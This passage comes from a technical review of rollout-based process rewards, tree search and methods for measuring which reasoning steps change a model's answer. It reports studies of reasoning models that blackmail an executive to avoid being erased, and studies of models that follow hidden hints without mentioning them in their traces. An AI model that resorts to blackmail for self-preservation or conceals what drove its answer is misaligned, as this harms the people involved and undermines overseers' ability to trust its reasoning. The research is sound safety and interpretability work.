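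Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also found that training against existing PRMs could push the reward up while accuracy fell. Their alternative, conditional reward modelling, predicts h(t), the chance that step t makes the solution unrecoverable given that it was still sound before. The chance that the solution is still sound after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

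and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). This is never positive, so a policy cannot raise its total by adding steps. It might discourage useful checking, though, if the verifier assigns even a small risk to every extra step.

The verifier learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. With up to 100 candidates per question, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.1% on MATH using this verifier, compared with 60.7% using an outcome reward model (ORM) and 60.1% using an ordinary process reward model (PRM) trained on the same data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 41.0% with the verifier, 36.7% with the ORM and 39.5% with the PRM. On the Qwen model, rollout labels alone therefore gave no advantage over an ORM, and how the verifier combined them mattered more. In reinforcement learning, conditional rewards did about as well as checking final answers against a key, so they are most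 useful when no key is available.

### Cheaper completers and step-level preferences

Xiong and colleagues used rollouts to train a model on pairs of steps. The model writes two possible next steps from the same prefix, and eight rollouts estimate the chance of success after each. Training then makes the step with the higher estimate more likely. They keep a pair only if the estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5.

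This filter would let through a lot of noise if each estimate were simply the fraction of eight rollouts that reached a correct answer. Two equally good steps, each leading to a correct answer half the time, would differ by enough to pass it in about half of all comparisons. Xiong and colleagues weight their rollouts in a way meant to reduce this noise.

They also reduced computation by using a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, which estimated future success about as accurately as an 8-billion-parameter one and ran much faster. A completer whose strengths and weaknesses differ from those of the model being trained gives biased values, but this method only requires it to rank two steps correctly. The bias becomes a problem on hard questions, where a small completer fails after either step and cannot rank them. For AIME and graduate-level science questions, they went back to using the model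 being trained as the completer.

With the same amount of training data, step-level preferences beat whole-answer preferences by 6 to 8 points on average across four benchmarks. But they scored about the same as GRPO on three models (47.8% against 48.4%, 60.3% against 59.9%, and 59.1% against 60.0%). The full system scored about 6 points higher than either method, but it also includes a separate planning component, so the gain cannot be attributed to rollouts alone.

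### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which helped AlphaGo master Go, builds a tree of partial solutions and favours branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The value of a branch is the average result of the completed attempts that pass through it. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that DeepSeek's R1 report describes difficulty in using this search to improve a model repeatedly. They suggest that part of the problem is how tree search counts visits. Two differently worded versions of the same approach count as separate branches, so the search keeps treating a familiar idea as new. Their method learns to recognise similar branches and shares visit counts between them.

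The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. DAPO is a method similar to GRPO. The entropy bonus rewards exploration without building a tree. "Search" means tree search at test time. It uses shared counts in the last row and standard counts elsewhere.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, no search | Qwen2.5-7B, search | Qwen3-4B, no search | Qwen3-4B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
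| DAPO | 21.6 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| DAPO with entropy bonus | 23.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 60.3 |
| Standard tree search | 22.3 | 27.8 | 53.3 | 62.1 |
| Tree search with shared counts | 24.3 | 32.8 | 54.0 | 66.5 |

Without search at test time, standard tree-search training beat DAPO by only 0.7 and 1.3 points, and the entropy bonus, which uses no tree, did slightly better. Even shared counts beat the entropy bonus by less than a point. Searching at test time added 6 to 8 points to the DAPO models. Some of that gain may come from voting, because the search rewarded attempts that agreed with the current majority answer. The search also used more compute than the single answers it was compared with.

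Tree search therefore looks more promising for answering hard questions than for training. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that tree search guided by a PRM beat beam search, best-of-N and majority voting when compute was plentiful, but best-of-N did better when time was short.

### When rollouts repay their cost

Rollouts are most clearly worthwhile when they train a verifier that will guide many searches. By the earlier estimate, Snell and colleagues' training labels took about 31 million rollouts, or as much text as some 15 million full solutions. If guided search needs only a fifth as many samples as best-of-128, it avoids about 100 samples per question. A verifier trained on a similar number of rollouts would then have to guide about 150,000 searches to avoid as much text generation as its training required, or about 360,000 if the reduction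 is only 1.5-fold. A popular product could reach either number quickly, but a research team testing 500 questions would fall far short.

During reinforcement learning, the developer has to keep running new rollouts as the policy changes. VinePPO's gains over PPO made up for this extra compute on answers of up to about a thousand tokens. None of these studies showed a similar advantage over GRPO at equal compute on traces of tens of thousands of tokens, so GRPO remains the sensible default when final answers are easy to check.

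Rollouts are harder still for agents that use tools, because each one may have to restore files, web pages or other software as well as the text. Zhang's survey describes AgentPRM, which avoids most of this restoring by learning each step's value from the predicted value of the next step. It needed about an eighth as many samples as a PRM trained on rollouts.

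## Which steps in a reasoning trace move the answer?

Most steps in a reasoning trace barely change the answer the model is heading for. In one small model, rollouts showed a clear effect for only about 2% of steps. In its correct solutions, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were rare, but they were more likely than other types to have such an effect. Other studies single out plans or calculations as important, and much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure importance. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small, and researchers often chose problems because the answer was uncertain.

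### Plans, doubts and calculations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues ranked the sentences of mathematical solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They tested the model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in all. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function. About a third were calculations, a fifth recalled facts, 16% made plans, and 14% expressed uncertainty or backtracked.

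They measured a sentence's importance in two ways. For forced-answer importance, they stopped the trace just before and just after the sentence, made the model answer immediately 100 times at each point, and compared the two sets of answers. For counterfactual importance, they let the model finish, running 100 rollouts from just before the sentence, where the model wrote a replacement, and 100 from just after it. A replacement often means the same as the original, so they kept only the rollouts in which a program that compares sentence meanings rated the replacement as dissimilar to the original.

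Both measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions of answers:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here P(x) is the share of rollouts that end in answer x without the sentence, and Q(x) is the share with it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the answers split evenly between 19 and 20 without the sentence, and 90% are 19 with it, the divergence is about 0.51.

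The two measures ranked the steps differently. Forced answers changed most after calculations, but in the rollouts, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces showed a similar pattern.

For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first answers 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. Rollout accuracy declined until sentence 13, where the model suggested converting the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. The two that set out to convert the whole number led to the right answer, and the other three led to a wrong one. Forcing the model to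 answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal its importance, because the model has chosen a better method but has not yet carried it out.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain why plans score higher than calculations. KL divergence can't be negative, so noise tends to push it up, especially when few replacements differ in meaning from the original. Calculations have few such replacements because the earlier text largely determines them, while plans have many. Noise should therefore inflate the scores of calculations more than those of plans.

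A bigger concern is that some of the difference between sentence types may reflect where they occur, because the answer is usually less settled early in a trace. Sentences that set up the problem come early and scored fairly high, while self-checks and final answers come late and scored low.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured attention inside the model. As the model writes each token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, most often plans, doubts and self-checks. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the rollouts. The researchers also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how much the later text changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the rollout effects and 0.19 with the attention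 scores. The correlations were positive in nearly all of the 20 traces, so the three measures agree to some extent. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, far too little for attention to replace rollouts in judging a particular sentence.

### How many steps have a clear effect?

Du and colleagues object to KL divergence because it doesn't show whether a step helps. A rise from 50% to 90% correct and a fall from 50% to 10% give the same value when there are only two possible answers. The divergence also grows when one wrong answer replaces another, even if the share of correct answers stays the same. They instead use advantage, which can be positive or negative and depends only on the chosen outcome.

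The study used 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to three years of AIME. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered each problem ten times with thinking mode off, giving 1,800 answers per model. The smallest model also answered the problems from GSM8K and two of the AIME sets with thinking mode on. The researchers ran 50 rollouts from every step and counted how many reached the same final answer as the original trace.

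A step counts as consequential if the jump-finding method described earlier attributes a change of more than 0.1 to it, in either direction. For the smallest model, about 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. The qualifying changes were large, with a median of 0.31.

These counts are probably too low, because in simulations based on the real traces, the method found 96% of changes of 0.3 but only about half of changes of 0.15. The steps it does find are reliable. When Du and colleagues selected steps with half of the rollouts and checked them with the other half, 97% to 99% passed again. With a simpler test that compared each step only with its neighbour, only 10% to 36% passed the second time.

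Most traces can contain at least one consequential step even when only a small share of all steps are consequential. Almost every answer on the AIME sets had one, while many on GSM8K and MATH had none. This difference follows from the fixed total described earlier, which is close to zero when the model nearly always reaches the same answer.

With thinking mode off, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the steps most often consequential in correct answers, although the models rarely wrote them. In wrong answers, the statement of the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model sometimes ends with a wrong answer that its earlier steps did not lead to. With thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were most often consequential in correct answers, which seems to conflict with Bogdan and colleagues' low scores for calculations.

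### Why the measures disagree about calculations

A model can depend on a calculation that has no advantage, such as the step "there are 33 multiples of 3" in the earlier example. If the step gave 34 and the model didn't correct it, the final answer would be 48 instead of 47.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this kind of dependence directly. The experimenters changed the model's internal representation of a stated step and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the altered step implied. The answer changed this way in 78.3% of 851 tests on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 9% to 12% when they altered random positions. The best result for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was 54.8%. Models often use the results they write down, even when those steps receive no credit in rollout estimates.

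The measures ask different questions about the same step:

| Measure | What the experimenter compares | Likely result for "there are 33 multiples of 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Immediate answers just before and just after the step | Fairly high, because less work remains |
| Advantage | Rollouts from just before and just after the step | Zero, because the model would write it anyway |
| Counterfactual importance | Rollouts with the step and with a step of different meaning | Low, because the model can count the multiples later |
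| Internal change | Answers with the original and an altered representation | High, because later steps use the number |

Du and colleagues derive a formula that connects advantage with counterfactual importance. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model writes step a after prefix s. The value of the prefix is a weighted average of the value after step a and the average value after all other steps, so the advantage of a over the alternatives alone is

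A(s, a) / (1 − π(a|s)).

If the model writes a step 95% of the time and the step's advantage is 0.02, its advantage over the alternatives is 0.02 divided by 0.05, or 0.4. But dividing by 0.05 also multiplies the sampling error by 20. With 100 rollouts, only about five would start with a different step, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure is unreliable with fewer than ten. Du and colleagues did not test the formula on real traces, partly because it is hard to tell when two steps really differ.

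Replacing a sentence with a different one may also only delay the calculation. If the model lists the multiples of 5 first, it can still count the multiples of 3 afterwards and reach 47. Forcing an answer leaves no room for that later step, so the credit goes to whichever sentence makes the result available.

That explains a pattern in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026). The study measured three open models' confidence when forced to answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at a single point. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, and later sentences had little effect on the forced answer. Stopping near this point shortened traces by up to 55% with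 little loss of accuracy.

The saving is useful, but the jump doesn't show that its sentence was decisive. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, so every trace they studied had a substantial rise somewhere. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether such jumps mark steps that the model needs. Cutting a trace just before a jump did less harm than cutting it at comparison points, though the experimenters had expected it to be especially harmful. The text before the jump was probably already enough for the model to work out the answer. In the problem about binary digits, the forced answer should likewise change only once the conversion is nearly finished, many sentences after the model chose to convert.

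Calculations rank high in Du and colleagues' thinking-mode results for a different reason. On both AIME sets, expressions of uncertainty were most often consequential in correct answers, and calculations ranked first only on GSM8K. A model with 1.7 billion parameters also makes more mistakes than one with 14 billion, so the small model's correct calculations are less certain beforehand and can raise its chance of success more.

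### Can a reader spot the steps that matter?

Reading a reasoning trace is a poor way to find the steps that move the answer. Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the question, the correct answer and the whole trace, and asked them to rate the importance of each step. They also trained versions of the same models, called critics, on rollout values from other problems.

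Du and colleagues ranked the steps by predicted importance and scored each ranking by its average precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. A random ranking scores about 0.02 because few steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from noisy rollouts. To estimate a realistic ceiling, they used half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half.

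The best untrained judge scored 0.065, compared with a ceiling of about 0.6. Training helped a lot for wrong answers but much less for correct ones. The table gives the results on new problems from the benchmarks used in training.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' average precision | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Share correct among the critics' top 0.5% of steps | 8–16% | 55–60% |
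| Ceiling | 72% | 61–62% |

In wrong answers, the critics' most confident choices were about as good as the noise allows. Du and colleagues suggest this is partly because a statement of the final answer is often consequential there and easy to recognise. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the step that made a correct solution possible.

A step's measured importance also depends on whether the outcome is matching the trace's own final answer or being correct. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering 53, which is wrong, and a 10% chance of answering correctly, and it then states that the answer is 53. Its chance of matching its own final answer rises from 5% to 100%, but its chance of being correct falls only from 10% to 0%. When Du and colleagues measured importance by correctness, the critics did at least as well on correct answers as on wrong ones, relative to chance, though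 they did worse overall. The contrast in the table therefore depends on measuring importance by agreement with the trace's own answer.

A more general reason is that advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which isn't in the trace. A remark that uncovers a sign error has a large advantage if the model would usually have missed the error, and almost none if the model would have caught it a line later. The critic with 27 billion parameters did only about as well as the one with 1.7 billion.

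Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found a similar weakness using another definition of importance. They started with correct solutions and removed sentences that gave the answer away, along with everything after the point where the model had enough to answer. They then kept deleting sentences as long as the model could still give the right answer in at least four of five attempts. Their best method, which used the model's internal activity to choose what to delete, left only 18% to 31% of the sentences that remained after the first step. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose by reading the text, 31% to 43% were left, more than the 22% to 33% left by deleting in random order.

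Gemini was also at most 60% accurate at telling needed sentences from removable ones, where chance is 50%. Small classifiers using the model's internal activity reached at least 80%. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone probably isn't enough to tell the sentences apart. But their classifiers worked equally well on the internal activity of a different model that had only read the trace, so the information must be recoverable from the text, even if a model does badly when asked to judge it in words. The labels for the sentences also came from the method based on internal activity, which may favour the classifiers.

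Du and colleagues' critic models had a comparable opportunity, since training adjusted the reading model's internal workings, but they still did badly on correct answers. The two results are consistent if removability depends mainly on what the text contains, while advantage also depends on the tendencies of the model that wrote it. Nikankin and colleagues also tried to sort the needed sentences by function, but the results were inconclusive, so plans and doubts may not be important by their measure.

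### Ideas that return after removal

A model can restate an idea soon after an experimenter removes it, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed two measures to deal with this. The first, resilience, counts how many times they have to resample before an idea stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence, and if the new text contains a close match, they resample again from that point. The second measure compares rollouts that contain the original sentence with rollouts in which nothing similar appears at any later point.

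Macar and colleagues applied both to a test scenario from Anthropic in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive will erase it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, the largest with more than 200 billion parameters, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

Statements in the traces such as "My primary goal is survival" had little effect on the outcome, though a reader might take them as the motive for the blackmail. They were the easiest sentences to eliminate and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Completely removing the idea changed the outcome by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and equally likely, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Plans, such as a proposal to email the executive about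 his affair, had larger effects.

The result for plans follows partly from how the effect is measured. A model can hardly blackmail someone without planning to, so rollouts in which no such plan ever appears are mostly ones in which the model did something else. Selecting rollouts this way should also exaggerate the effect of self-preservation if models that care about survival both mention it and resort to blackmail. Macar and colleagues still found almost no effect of self-preservation, which makes that finding more convincing.

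This result applies to sentences about wanting to survive, but not necessarily to the motive itself. Every rollout still starts from emails that announce the shutdown, so the model can act to prevent it without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences current models.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

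Researchers have often tested whether reasoning matters by writing their own sentence into a trace. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, in which they drew many possible next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning. They wanted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. They also tried sentences from other models and from the same model's other traces.

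Handwritten and borrowed sentences had average effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some of them eliminated blackmail completely. Macar and colleagues also examined the text just around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence or changed its plan:

| Test | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, resampled | Changed plan, handwritten | Changed plan, resampled |
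|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In mathematics the pattern reversed, and the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that correcting a calculation depends less on context than changing strategy does. Even in the blackmail test, handwritten sentences changed the plan nearly as often as resampled ones, so the difference in final outcomes must come largely from what happened later. Models may return to the original plan after an inserted sentence that doesn't fit the context.

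How specific a sentence is may also matter. A typical handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could follow almost anything. One resampled sentence was an objection to a particular plan, that the model's idea of using another person's access was speculative. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using the model's own words from the benefit of a more relevant objection.

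Edits to stated facts can have strong effects. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, rewriting a step in the text changed the answer as predicted 11.4 percentage points more often than altering the model's internal representation of that step did. Depending on the edit, changing the text can therefore make a step look more or less important than other methods do. Rollouts avoid unnatural text because the model itself writes everything after the prefix, but they can test only steps that the model is reasonably likely to write.

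### Hidden hints and open cues

A hint in the question can change the answer without appearing in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least ten percentage points more often, and for each they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening of the trace after the same question without the hint and ran 100 rollouts, adding one more sentence of the trace each time.

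Macar and colleagues found that the model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Across the traces, models with a hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

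Some rise was inevitable because the traces were selected for ending in the hinted answer. Its gradual pace is more informative, and a natural comparison would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those rise just as gradually, the pattern reflects how this model usually reasons its way to a wrong answer and provides little evidence about hints.

Du and colleagues ran a related test with the smallest Qwen3 model in thinking mode. They used 100 personal stories from an internet forum whose readers had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, and asked the model whether it agreed. In a second version, they added a cue saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The cue reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, and the share of steps that were consequential from 5.0% to 1.4%. The drop also appeared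 in stories where the model had already given the expert's answer without the cue.

The cue raised the share of responses that agreed with the expert from 37% to 95%. If the model is already almost certain to give that answer before it starts reasoning, later steps have little room to raise the value. The test therefore shows that the cue largely settled the answer in advance. It doesn't show that the traces hid the reason for the answer, and in the example that Du and colleagues print, the model refers to the expert before answering.

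Macar and colleagues' hint worked gradually, while Du and colleagues' cue seems to have worked at once. This is probably mainly because Macar and colleagues removed the hint before running rollouts, so they measured only the bias that the written reasoning carried. Du and colleagues left the cue in the question, where it influenced every rollout from the start. If Macar and colleagues had left the hint in, their rollouts would probably have favoured the hinted answer from the first sentence on many questions, and the reasoning would have seemed to contribute less.

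### What the choice of models, problems and steps leaves open

Bogdan and colleagues needed problems that the model solved only some of the time, since rollouts show little when the answer is almost certain. But this choice guarantees that the chance of a correct answer changes during a trace. If the model solves a problem 25% to 75% of the time, the advantages in a correct trace must add up to between 0.25 and 0.75. Their 20 traces can show which sentences matter on such problems, but not how often any sentence matters in ordinary use. Du and colleagues used a broader set, though half of their problems came from AIME, which is very hard for models of that size.

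Step counts also depend on where researchers divide the text. A paragraph's advantage is the sum of its sentences' advantages. If five consecutive sentences each raise the value by 0.06, none of them passes a threshold of 0.1, but a paragraph containing all five raises the value by 0.30 and passes. The division also affects percentages. If only one sentence in a trace has a large effect, the share of steps with a large effect is 2% when the trace is divided into 50 paragraphs and 0.5% when it is divided into 200 sentences. Du and colleagues divided traces at blank lines and Bogdan and colleagues at sentences, so their counts and rankings of step types are not directly comparable.

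A threshold of 0.1 also excludes small effects that may matter when they recur. To look for these, Macar and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model decide whether to interview a job candidate. They sampled 500 traces for each version of a résumé, ran only one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects within groups of similar sentences. Sentences restating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the model's probability of choosing to interview by up to 7.5 percentage points. On one résumé, sentences noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

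The listed effects were all below ten points, so none would count as consequential by Du and colleagues' standard. Yet sentences that favoured one outcome appeared at different rates for candidates with different names, and on average these sentences accounted for about three-quarters of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. The same analysis shows why counting which sentences precede an answer isn't enough. A statement that the answer is therefore no came before a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome.

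The effect of model size is harder to test. Du and colleagues found that step types ranked in largely the same order across three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the harder benchmarks, which is some evidence that the patterns aren't peculiar to one small model. But all three models belong to one family, and the comparison covers only answers written with thinking mode off. Outside researchers can't easily extend it to the strongest commercial models, because rollouts require restarting a model partway through its reasoning, and companies such as OpenAI hide that reasoning.

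## Can rollout values explain why longer reasoning raises accuracy?

Rollout values can explain why one attempt at a question succeeded and another failed, but not why a model becomes more accurate when it reasons for longer. A rollout from the question alone includes a full reasoning trace, so the value before the first step is the model's accuracy with reasoning. On average, that value does not change over the steps that follow. To measure the gain from reasoning, researchers have to compare that accuracy with the model's accuracy when it reasons less or not at all.

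### Why the average advantage is zero

As noted earlier, the steps a model might write next have an average advantage of zero when the same model writes the trace and the rollouts. Since this is true at every prefix, it is also true of any number of steps together. If s_t is the prefix after t steps, averaging over all the traces the model might write gives

E[V(s_t)] = V(s₀) for every t.

The starting value V(s₀) is the chance that a complete attempt succeeds, which is pass@1 with full reasoning. If that chance is 60%, the value rises by 0.4 in the 60% of traces that end correctly and falls by 0.6 in the other 40%. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

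Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call the rollout value of a prefix its "potential" and prove that the average potential never falls as the trace gets longer. But their proof covers only traces that end in the correct answer. Among those traces, the average value after t steps is

V(s₀) + Var[V(s_t)] / V(s₀),

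and among traces that end in a wrong answer it is

V(s₀) − Var[V(s_t)] / (1 − V(s₀)).

The variance of rollout values across traces can only grow as the traces approach their outcomes, so the average value rises among traces that turn out correct and falls among the rest. Suppose a model picks at random between an approach that works 70% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. Its starting value is 0.50. After the choice, the average value is 0.58 among the correct traces and 0.42 among the incorrect ones. A random choice can't have made the model more accurate, so the rise to 0.58 comes entirely from looking only at successes. Bachmann and colleagues connect the rising average with the idea that reasoning accumulates evidence, but the average would rise even if reasoning accumulated none.

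*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) runs into a similar problem. It argues that a strategy that reliably narrows down the possible solutions earns repeated positive advantages, which can happen while the model uses the strategy only some of the time. Once the model uses it on every attempt, the model's chance of success is high from the start, and the advantages average zero again.

The zero average depends on the trace being an ordinary sample from the model that writes the rollouts. A trace from verifier-guided search isn't an ordinary sample, because the system keeps some steps and discards others. If the model in the example wrote two openings and a perfect verifier kept the better one, the average value would rise from 0.50 to 0.60. Rollouts can therefore account for gains from search.

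Rollout values can also measure how much one model's reasoning helps another. Bachmann and colleagues found that as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace let weaker models solve problems they had previously failed. The average value rose because the weaker models would seldom have written that opening themselves.

### The same reasoning measured in two ways

A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a model reasons for 4,000 tokens on every question in a benchmark. At several points in each trace, an experimenter collects forced answers and runs full rollouts, then averages each measure over all questions and traces.

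| Reasoning tokens so far | Forced-answer accuracy | Rollout value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Accuracy rises by 0.70 from the start of the reasoning to the end when measured by forced answers, but doesn't change when measured by rollouts. Both columns are right. The difference between them at each point is how much the remaining reasoning adds to accuracy, which is 0.70 at the start and zero at the end.

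Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that works out a long true-or-false expression piece by piece and reaches the right answer from any point at which the experimenter restarts it. Each piece is logically necessary but has an advantage of zero. They say this is not a flaw, because such a step adds no new information about how the attempt will end. That is a fair defence if the question is what made one trace differ from another. But if the model could only guess without writing the pieces down, reasoning would have raised its accuracy from 50% to 100% through steps that each have an advantage of zero.

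Bachmann and colleagues note that rollouts offer no insight into questions the model always gets right. Reasoning may well help most on those questions.

### Were the problems solved before the response began?

Du and colleagues sorted traces by how their rollout value changed from beginning to end. They called a value "high" if they could be confident that it was above 0.5, which with 50 rollouts takes at least 32 successes. Their six patterns are:

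- high throughout
- a gradual climb from a low start to a high finish
- a sudden climb, in which one step covers at least half of the rise
- high at both ends with a dip between
- high at some point but not at the end
- never high.

Turning on thinking mode in the smallest Qwen3 model raised the share of responses whose rollout values were high throughout from 24% to 61%. With thinking off, moving from the smallest to the largest model raised it from 25% to 39%. Nearly all of the increase came from responses whose values would otherwise never have been high. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and scale help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", rather than because more responses recover partway through.

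The data don't support that reading of thinking mode. If thinking raises a model's accuracy on a question from 10% to 90%, every thinking trace on that question starts with a rollout value of 0.90, whatever the reasoning then does. The gain therefore has to appear as a higher starting value. This follows from how *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the answer probabilities at a prefix as an average over all the reasoning that could follow. A high value at the first step means the model will probably solve the problem, but it may still need thousands of tokens to do so.

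The increase from 24% to 61% shows that thinking made the model reliable on many more questions. The 61% may be somewhat too high, because Du and colleagues dropped the longest thinking traces, which tend to come from hard questions.

Du and colleagues didn't collect forced answers at the first step, which would test whether the problems were already solved by then. Results from other models suggest that this is unlikely for hard problems. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models for answers with no written reasoning. On problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics competition, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 3% to 10% right, although Gemini 3 Flash got 50%.

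The patterns are more informative about how a model arrives at a wrong answer. Du and colleagues measured the chance of reaching the same wrong answer as the original trace. That chance was high throughout in 12.4% of wrong responses with thinking on, but in only 1% to 3% with thinking off. The thinking model usually drifted into its mistake, with the chance climbing gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Without thinking, sudden climbs were somewhat more common than gradual ones. Rollouts can support these findings because they allow a comparison between what happened in a trace and what usually happens.

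### What happens when a model has to answer early

Before reasoning models existed, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used forced answers in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote about four sentences before each answer. They cut the text after every sentence and checked whether the model's answer matched the one it gave with the full text. On three of eight multiple-choice tests, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

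Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had the second-highest rate of changed answers, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of similar length, which gave the model more computation but no text to build on. Accuracy didn't improve, so for that model the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the number of tokens.

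More recent studies often find that a model's answer stops changing early in its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, mathematics, search queries and the choice of software tools. The forced answer changed during reasoning on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%.

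Reasoning could still have contributed a lot. If 32% of answers change and nearly all of the changes are from wrong to right, accuracy could rise by almost 32 points. The average also includes tool selection, where answers rarely changed.

The benefit of longer reasoning depends heavily on the task. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 67% of questions, and reasoning added just 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that nearly half of a model's correct solutions stayed correct when it kept only the first quarter of its reasoning. The rest needed more, but the final quarter of the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy.

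In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly asks for factual knowledge, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. They tried to predict each model's final answer in three ways: forcing an early answer, training small classifiers called probes on the model's internal activity, and asking another language model to read the trace so far.

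On MMLU, forced answers and probes usually matched the final answer from the start, long before the reader could tell what it would be. In one example, a probe was more than 90% confident at the first step, and its confidence didn't change while R1 went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, forced answers, probes and the reader all started near chance and improved together as the trace went on. The contrast between the two benchmarks was strong for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS.

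The forced answers are better evidence here than the probes. A probe learns to predict the answer the model will eventually give, which is also what rollouts estimate. An accurate early prediction could therefore mean only that the model will reliably work out the answer later. A forced answer leaves almost no room for further work, so on MMLU the answer must have been available early.

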